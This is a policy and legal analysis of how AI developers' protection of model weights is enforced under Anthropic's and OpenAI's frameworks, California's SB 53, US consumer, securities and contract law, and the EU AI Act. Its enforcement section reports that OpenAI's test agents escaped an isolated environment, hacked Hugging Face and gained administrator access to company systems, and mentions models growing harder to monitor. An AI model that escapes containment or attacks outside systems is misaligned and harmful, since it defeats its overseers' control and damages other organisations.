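A thorough inspector learns much of what a spy would want to know, including where the weights are, who can open them and which weaknesses remain. An inspector who walks past a researcher's screen could see a training method. Each inspector is also another person a foreign government could bribe or hack. A developer should not lose trade-secret protection just by sharing secrets with inspectors who have agreed to keep them confidential, but that protection would do little to undo the harm if an inspector leaked them.

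The conflict between security and outside inspection gets worse as security improves. RAND's SL4 measures include preventing third-party access. The draft SL5 standard bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from protected areas, and lets only people with the strictest vetting enter without an escort. An outside inspector could still visit with an escort, but the escort would influence what the inspector saw.

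RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations. A developer there might reasonably fear that a government inspector's notes would reach those services. Similarly, a private auditor who also works for a competitor might reveal the developer's training methods to that competitor.

Inspectors can best reduce these risks by using checks that do not require access to the secrets. An auditor can test a transfer cap with random data, and a chip can prove what software it runs without revealing the weights. Inspectors who need to read sensitive plans can do so on the developer's premises and leave with only their conclusions. A developer could also divide the work, so that one inspector examines the network, another the staff vetting and a third the buildings. Nobody outside the company would then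 know all of its defences, but the inspectors might miss a weakness that is visible only when their findings are combined.

Publishing the results creates a similar problem, because a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Mitch and colleagues imagine a regulator that would publish an annual report on common weaknesses without naming companies, and could separately name companies that failed to comply. Customers and the public would have to trust the regulator's account of everything else.

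Developers could also build data centres that are easier to inspect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with strictly separated sections, links that carry data in only one direction, and critical components that engineers verify mathematically. The centres would run fixed software and have few outside connections, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response but not for general use. These restrictions would also help inspectors. An audit of an ordinary data centre can soon be out of date because the software changes constantly, but findings about a fixed system would probably still be true months later.

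## Holding American developers to their security promises

No American agency inspects AI developers' weight security the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power plants. Instead, developers have written their own security promises. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish such promises and keep them, and general laws against deception and fraud may also apply. Authorities opened several cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but no known case is mainly about protecting weights.

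### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's promise is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. If a model's abilities reach a stated threshold, Anthropic must move to a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level has separate protections against misuse by customers and theft of weights.

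Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the company's previous best model had not required these protections, and that the company had not established that Opus 4 did but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes this limit as a way to stop anyone from stealing a complete set. Anthropic did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

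Eight days before the activation, Anthropic reduced the list of attackers that ASL-3 was supposed to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and foreign states' less targeted hacking campaigns, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process weights.

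This is a large exception because it covers the employees who could most easily steal the weights. Many engineers need such systems to train or run models. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees. The change came just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, which suggests that it could not have met the earlier version in time. In Anthropic's defence, it is very hard to stop a determined engineer who works with the weights every day, and disclosing an exception is better than making a promise the company knows it cannot keep.

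Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. In its announcement, it wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since May 2025, so it still claimed that level of protection for the relevant models. But it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier versions had at least set a consequence for Anthropic if its security fell behind. Version 3.0 relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, in which Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own risks.

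### What OpenAI and Google promised, and who checked

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties security to a model's abilities. The April 2025 version requires layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits for a model that reaches the "High" level. It focuses on these practices and gives less detail than Anthropic's policy about which attackers they should stop. An outsider could therefore check whether OpenAI had held an audit, but would have trouble judging whether its security was good enough.

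Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets are clearer than OpenAI's. However, Google called them recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar measures, so a court would struggle to treat them as promises.

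At the White House in July 2023, all three companies had already made a simpler promise to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to guard their unreleased weights. Almost any amount of spending would satisfy that promise.

No outside body has published a finding that any of the three companies met its own standard for protecting weights. Under Anthropic's policy at the time of the activation, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the company had met ASL-3. The policy provided for independent security tests, but the testers would report to Anthropic's managers. It also provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed the policy's procedures, which is much easier to pass than a test in which someone tries to steal the weights. The companies do hold general security certificates that business customers ask for,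 but the auditors who grant them check ordinary controls, such as how staff get and lose access to systems, and do not try to steal a model.

### California makes the promise a duty

California turned the voluntary framework into a legal requirement with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that these are developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

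Each of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". Claude's weights, for example, should count as unreleased because Anthropic has never published them, even though anyone can use the model.

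The developer must also follow the framework, which is the law's most important addition. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment, but now the state's attorney general can sue it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, although lawmakers added an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly staff's analysis of the bill.

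SB 53 does not specify how strong the security must be, so Anthropic's exception for sophisticated insiders would probably be lawful if the company's published framework included it. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that could not meet its own standard could therefore lower it and explain why. The attorney general could still sue over the period before the change, but would first have to learn that the company had fallen short.

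Officials might not learn of a theft even if it succeeds. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that part of the law.

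Two other provisions of SB 53 might reveal a security weakness. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who disclose such risks and lets them sue an employer who retaliates. An engineer who knows that the weights are on a badly protected server is probably a better source than the published framework, because the company can cut trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

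### A penalty worth eight minutes of revenue

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had allowed $10 million. For a developer that only just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is

1,000,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.2% of a year's revenue.

For the leading companies it is far less. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is about $124,000 a minute. The company would therefore earn the maximum penalty in

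1,000,000 ÷ 124,000 ≈ 8 minutes.

The attorney general could allege several violations, such as one for ignoring a security control and another for making a false statement about it, but it would take 65 maximum penalties to reach 0.1% of that revenue.

Stronger security could easily cost more than the penalty. Suppose a developer would have to spend $50 million to meet its own published standard, and sees a 20% chance of being caught if it doesn't. Its expected penalty for one violation is $200,000. The risk that a thief could take a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is a better reason to spend the money, and SB 53 adds little to it. The law also gives officials no power to halt training or withdraw a model.

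A lawsuit would still hurt a developer in other ways, because its managers would have to answer questions under oath and customers would read the allegations. Bonta's office is also hiring the staff to bring such a case. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

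### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, so it too relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves. It differs mainly in its deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours, and its maximum penalties, which are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Based on Anthropic's figures, $3 million is about 24 minutes of revenue. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office might notice a vague or outdated security promise that a prosecutor with many other cases would miss.

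Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. These could fill the largest gap in the California law, because someone other than the developer would check whether the company follows its framework. How well they protect weights will depend on whether the auditors examine security controls directly or mostly read documents. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, and left them out of SB 53. He predicted that they might return under the next governor.

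The same article describes a threat to all three states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, aiming to establish one national policy. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

### Deceiving customers

A promise can also become binding because a company used it to win customers. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. The FTC can do this without a law about AI, even if nothing has been stolen.

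The FTC has often used this power to police ordinary data security. In January 2025 it accused GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, of misleading customers about how well it protected them. GoDaddy settled under an order that required it to set up a proper security programme and let an outside assessor review it every two years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks the order. A similar order would back an AI developer's promise with an outside assessor and a standard that the company cannot rewrite, neither of which SB 53 provides.

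This law is harder to apply to stolen weights than to stolen customer data. Customers suffer when a thief takes their passwords, but if a thief copies Claude's weights, they still have Claude and may notice nothing. Anthropic could argue that few people choose a chatbot because its weights are hard to steal. The FTC could answer that banks and government agencies care whether their supplier can keep out spies, and that a company careless with its own most valuable file is probably careless with its customers' files too. That argument is reasonable, but the FTC would win more easily if the same weakness had exposed customer data.

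A precise promise would also be easier for the FTC to prove false. If a developer says that two people must approve every access to the weights, a single log entry could disprove it.

### Deceiving investors

Investors have a more obvious interest in weight security, because they are buying part of a company whose value depends on its models. Federal securities law forbids false statements about important facts when a company sells shares, even if the shares do not trade on an exchange. Investors can also sue on their own, without a regulator, whereas SB 53 gives private parties no right to enforce a developer's framework.

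The Securities and Exchange Commission tested this approach against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. SolarWinds had posted a security statement on its website that described strong passwords and strict limits on access. The commission alleged that SolarWinds employees knew this was untrue. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the claim about the website statement proceed, even though SolarWinds had written the statement for customers rather than investors. The commission chose to drop the rest of the case in November 2025.

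A similar suit against an AI developer would need a specific false statement and investors who lost money because of it. Companies listed on an American exchange, such as Google's parent Alphabet, must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A theft of Gemini's weights might well be material. OpenAI and Anthropic would take on the same duty if they listed their shares. This rule could therefore require a developer to disclose a theft that caused no injury, even though SB 53 would let the developer keep it secret.

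### False claims in government contracts

A government contract can impose security rules that a developer would not adopt voluntarily. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address insider threats, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft, cover a system's weights as well as its code, and require the strongest protection for the most capable systems. The department must then add the framework to its contracting rules. Until it does, the act does not bind developers directly.

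Once a contract contains such a rule, a developer that lies about following it risks a suit under the False Claims Act. The Act covers false claims for government money made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must be important enough to affect the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower can start the case and usually receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

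The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how this works. In 2021 the company gave itself a security score of 104 on a Defense Department scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company its true score was −142. The company took almost a year to correct the record, and by then prosecutors had sent it a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Prosecutors did not have to show that a spy had exploited the weaknesses.

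The sums could be much larger for an AI developer. If the Defense Department paid $50 million for a model and proved that false security claims had made it worthless, the damages would be $150 million, or 150 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The developer would argue that the model worked and the government lost much less. Even so, this seems the strongest of the indirect routes. The buyer can set a precise standard, the person who knows the truth has a financial reason to reveal it, and the developer cannot weaken its duties without the buyer's agreement. This route protects only the models the government buys, though a developer would probably find it awkward to guard those models' weights well and keep others on an ordinary server.

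### What enforcers did in 2026

The most prominent enforcement followed an attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Authorities and campaigners took other legal steps that year.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 | Safeguards against a model that misbehaves |
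| June | Florida sues OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users |
| August | State attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Cybersecurity incidents involving its models |
| September and October | The FTC confirms an inquiry, then demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents and possible harm to consumers |
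| October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Harm to ChatGPT users |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it |

The Midas Project's complaint is the only one on the list that relies on SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI had treated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied the safeguards its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods.

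The attorney general has not publicly brought a case over the complaint, but the complaint shows how a developer might defend a weak security promise. The company writes the framework, so it can claim to know what an unclear sentence meant, and the good-faith exemption would make that claim more useful. A court might still read an ambiguous promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts.

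*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Officials therefore turned to older laws. An August letter to OpenAI, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), said the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the coalition believed that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

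California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

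Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly because they offer more. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That sounds trivial beside SB 53's $1 million, and if each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported to his office counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

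80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But a court can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading messages that reached the public. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of medical implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted more than 240,000 violations. A false security promise on a popular website could in principle produce a similar total.

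The state's allegation closest to weight security is that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An intruder with that much access, whether a person or a program, might be able to reach weights. But IBTimes UK's account does not mention any stolen weights, and the suit is mostly about what OpenAI's models did to other people's computers.

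The FTC's inquiry could extend further. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the inquiry said the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make senior executives testify (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

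Those are the documents the FTC would need to compare a company's promises with its practice. The reported demands do not single out weights, but a request for records of security incidents could reveal an attempted theft. The stated concern is harm to consumers, so the investigators will probably look first at models that hacked websites or deceived their users. FTC investigations often last more than a year, and many end without a case.

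### Will companies promise less?

The main objection to enforcing these promises is that companies will respond by making fewer of them. Anthropic voluntarily listed the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. If a precise list can lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers will recommend a vague one, and outsiders will know less about its security. A company might also avoid testing its own defences, because a written record of a bad result makes it harder to claim that a false statement was an honest mistake. MORSECORP, for example, got into trouble partly because it had asked a consultant to assess its security.

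Anthropic's record gives the objection some support. It narrowed ASL-3 just before the standard applied, and less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped its pledge to pause. But this doesn't prove that fear of liability caused either change. The first came before California had passed the law, and Anthropic could have made the second for commercial reasons alone.

SB 53 already requires large developers to publish something about how they protect weights. If a developer's text is vague, customers and journalists can compare it with a competitor's. But the comparison won't worry a company much if its competitors are equally vague, and the twelve frameworks that researchers scored in 2025 suggest that they are.

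It would be better for the law to set the minimum itself, because a developer cannot escape a required standard by promising less. The defence authorisation act does this for models that the Pentagon buys. A state could do the same by, for example, requiring every large developer to log all access to its weights and report any theft within days. Lawmakers could also reduce the penalty for a company that finds, reports and fixes a weakness, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment. Developers would then have a reason to keep testing their defences.

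Minimum standards also have drawbacks, because officials may choose the wrong measures or update them too slowly, as happened with the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. But without a minimum, the objection is largely right. Under SB 53, a developer that promises strong protection takes on legal risk that less careful competitors can largely avoid by promising little.

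## Security duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to protect the most capable models from theft, whether or not they have promised to do so. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this duty through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Later that month, it asked leading developers how they would stop people from stealing their models. By early December, it had not publicly accused any of them of breaking the duty.

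The security duty exists to protect the public, and the Act gives the Commission no power over someone who steals model weights. The developer could be fined for protecting them poorly.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. Under the Act's definition, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a systemic risk comes specifically from high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because it could harm, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

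The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The duty applies to any such model sold in the EU, even if its weights are stored in Virginia. But the article does not define "adequate".

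### The Code of Practice

Independent experts filled that gap with a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The relevant part, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given its models' capabilities.

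The Code's compulsory list of attackers does not include foreign intelligence services, although a developer with a very capable model would struggle to argue that it does not expect them to attack. The list does include insiders, which could be awkward for Anthropic, which has signed the Code. In May 2025 the company excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its ASL-3 standard should stop. Anthropic could reply that it still defends against other insiders and that the Code does not require protection against every insider.

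An appendix lists the measures that signatories must take to meet their goal. These are the ones that bear most directly on stolen weights:

| Aim | Measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| Know where the weights are | A secure register of every device and place that stores them |
| Prevent copying | Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage |
| Protect stored weights | 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
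| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Limit access | Named people and programs only, reviewed at least every six months |
| Slow down a theft | Limits on the rate of output from systems that can reach the weights |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, training and periodic tests of staff integrity |
| Test the defences | Outside security reviews and frequent simulated attacks, as the risk requires |

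A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change to the AI Office in a report, which it normally submits by the time it puts the model on the market. The report also describes the Security Goal and how the defences meet it, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights. The signatory may not redact the report unless national-security law requires it to. The AI Office therefore receives much more detail than developers publish in their California frameworks.

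The Code protects weights better than it protects algorithmic secrets. Its general rules on passwords and software updates help protect both, but its detailed measures concern weights.

The security commitment has two exceptions. It ends when the developer publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. As a result, when Moonshot or Meta releases a stronger open-weight model, the release can free competitors from the commitment for some of their closed models. The text gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

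Companies that do not sign the Code of Practice still have to comply with Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they may do so by "other appropriate methods". Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Non-signatories have more freedom to design their own defences, but they have to persuade the AI Office that those defences are adequate without an agreed text to rely on. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

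### From a question to a fine

The Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in stages:

1. It asks for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. It requires the developer to correct the problem. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market.
4. It sends the developer its preliminary findings, gives it at least 21 days to reply, and can then impose a fine.

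These stages usually follow this order, but the Commission can skip some of them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. If the Commission sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can keep a model off the market based on an apparent infringement. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

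The Commission may also act on information from a whistleblower or a warning from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts who can send the AI Office a formal alert by majority vote. PPC Land reports that these powers will not cover models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of

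€15,000,000 ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

Google's parent Alphabet reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about

0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion,

or eleven days of revenue. California's maximum penalty is trivial by comparison. The Commission would probably impose much less than the maximum for a first offence, since *Article 101* requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

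### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers three weeks after it gained them, sending requests that Euractiv described in "EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices". According to the summary in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked developers how they prevented people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protected its physical infrastructure. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

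Probably not all of the more than 30 companies that received requests had to answer questions about theft. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security and went to developers including makers of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* similarly reports that only developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

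The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She had earlier said that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request, but the rules for general-purpose models seem to be different. Mondaq says their developers can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, and Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen said before August that such requests would become mandatory. A developer that treated the requests as voluntary because of their title would therefore be taking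 a large risk.

The companies replied, and by November the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions were mostly about what the models did, but changes that keep a model inside its test environment may also make it harder for the model to copy out its weights.

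The Commission still depends heavily on developers to report incidents, so it may not learn of a theft that a developer has not noticed. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

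Three European campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

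Evaluations need skilled staff. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. According to Agence Europe, the unit had just over 40 in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80, and many would presumably work on risks other than theft.

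### Protecting secrets from the inspector

To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

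There is a good reason for that last power, because a developer that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But logs are one of the main defences against insiders. If someone copied the weights while logging was off, the developer might never learn who did it. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing the model on the developer's premises, with no means of taking the weights away, or by letting a party independent of both keep the logs.

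The Act requires the Commission to request only the information it strictly needs, protect that information with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when it is no longer needed. The same rules apply to the outside experts the Commission appoints. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their security arrangements and consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object if they doubt an expert's independence.

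The Commission must also protect secrets during proceedings. A developer that faces a fine has a right to see the documents behind the preliminary findings, some of which may come from competitors or customers. The Commission redacts business secrets from the developer's copies. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full versions but may not share the contents with their client. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

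These rules should protect documents better than training methods, which an expert can remember.

### Does Mistral get easier treatment?

Mistral, based in Paris, is the obvious company to check for favouritism towards a European developer. The French state has an interest in its success. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has invested in several of its funding rounds, including a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models.

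France also tried to weaken the law while governments were negotiating it. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models underlying AI products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, argued publicly against strict regulation.

This is good evidence that France wanted lighter rules for companies like Mistral, but France did not get most of what it asked for. The final Act contains binding duties and fines. Its exemptions for open-source models relieve developers of some paperwork but do not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed a letter from European business leaders asking for a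 two-year delay. The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models take effect the following month anyway.

The Commission, not national authorities, enforces these rules, so France cannot simply exempt Mistral now. Favouritism would require French influence in Brussels, and the public record of the August requests does not show any. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that some recipients were in Europe, but the Commission has not said whether Mistral was one of them. Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none had replied by publication. Mistral may have received questions about theft, or it may be one of the developers the Commission left out because it was in close contact with them. Mistral's omission would not prove favouritism unless the Commission had treated American companies in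 the same position differently.

The extra questions in November went to two American companies, but both had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations, which is sufficient reason to question a company wherever it is based.

It is also uncertain which of Mistral's models Article 55 covers. Mistral has signed the Code, but signing does not show that it has a model with systemic risk. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses about 41 billion of its weights for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, its training would have passed the Act's threshold if it had used more than

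10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 41 trillion. That is a large amount of text but not an impossible one, and Mistral has not published the figure.

Even if Large 3 did pass the threshold, that would now matter little for its weights, because Mistral published them at release. Any duty under the Code to keep them secret ended then, eight months before the Commission could impose a fine. Mistral might still have had to assess the model's risks and report incidents. For an open-weight developer, the security duty matters mainly during training, when a thief could take an unfinished model or remove safeguards that the developer planned to keep.

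Mistral also has closed models, and it installs some of them on customers' own servers, which makes them harder to protect. A customer's employee, for example, leaked the Mistral model in January 2024. Under the Code, the register of weights would have to include these copies. But Mistral's closed models may well be less capable than the best Chinese open-weight ones, in which case the Code's security commitment would not apply to them.

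The maximum fine does not favour Mistral either. If Mistral's turnover was below €500 million, its maximum would be €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, that is 7.5% of turnover, while Alphabet's maximum is 3%.

If the Commission never questions Mistral about weight security, the most likely reason is therefore that Mistral has few weights that the rules require it to guard. A closed Mistral model that was above the threshold and better than every open-weight model would be a real test of the Commission's impartiality. The Commission would then have the same grounds to ask Mistral about theft as it had to ask OpenAI, and the French army might be using the model.

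## How Washington's interest in the labs affects enforcement

The federal government buys models from American developers, tests them, investigates the companies and promotes them as champions against China. President Trump has also considered making the government a shareholder. The same administration decides whom to prosecute, sanction or sue. In 2026 it accused Chinese companies of copying Anthropic's models while the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a security risk. France, by contrast, has invested in Mistral and its army can use the company's models, but France does not enforce the AI Act.

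### Customer, partner, regulator and promoter

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. A military customer wants to use the model as it likes, but it also wants its supplier to guard the weights well, because an enemy with a copy could practise tricking the model that American forces use.

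The government is also a security partner. Its experts test new models for dangerous abilities, and its agents warn companies about spies. As a regulator, it can investigate a developer's claims or restrict access to a model. It also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which gives it reason both to punish foreign copiers and to avoid burdening domestic developers with expensive security rules.

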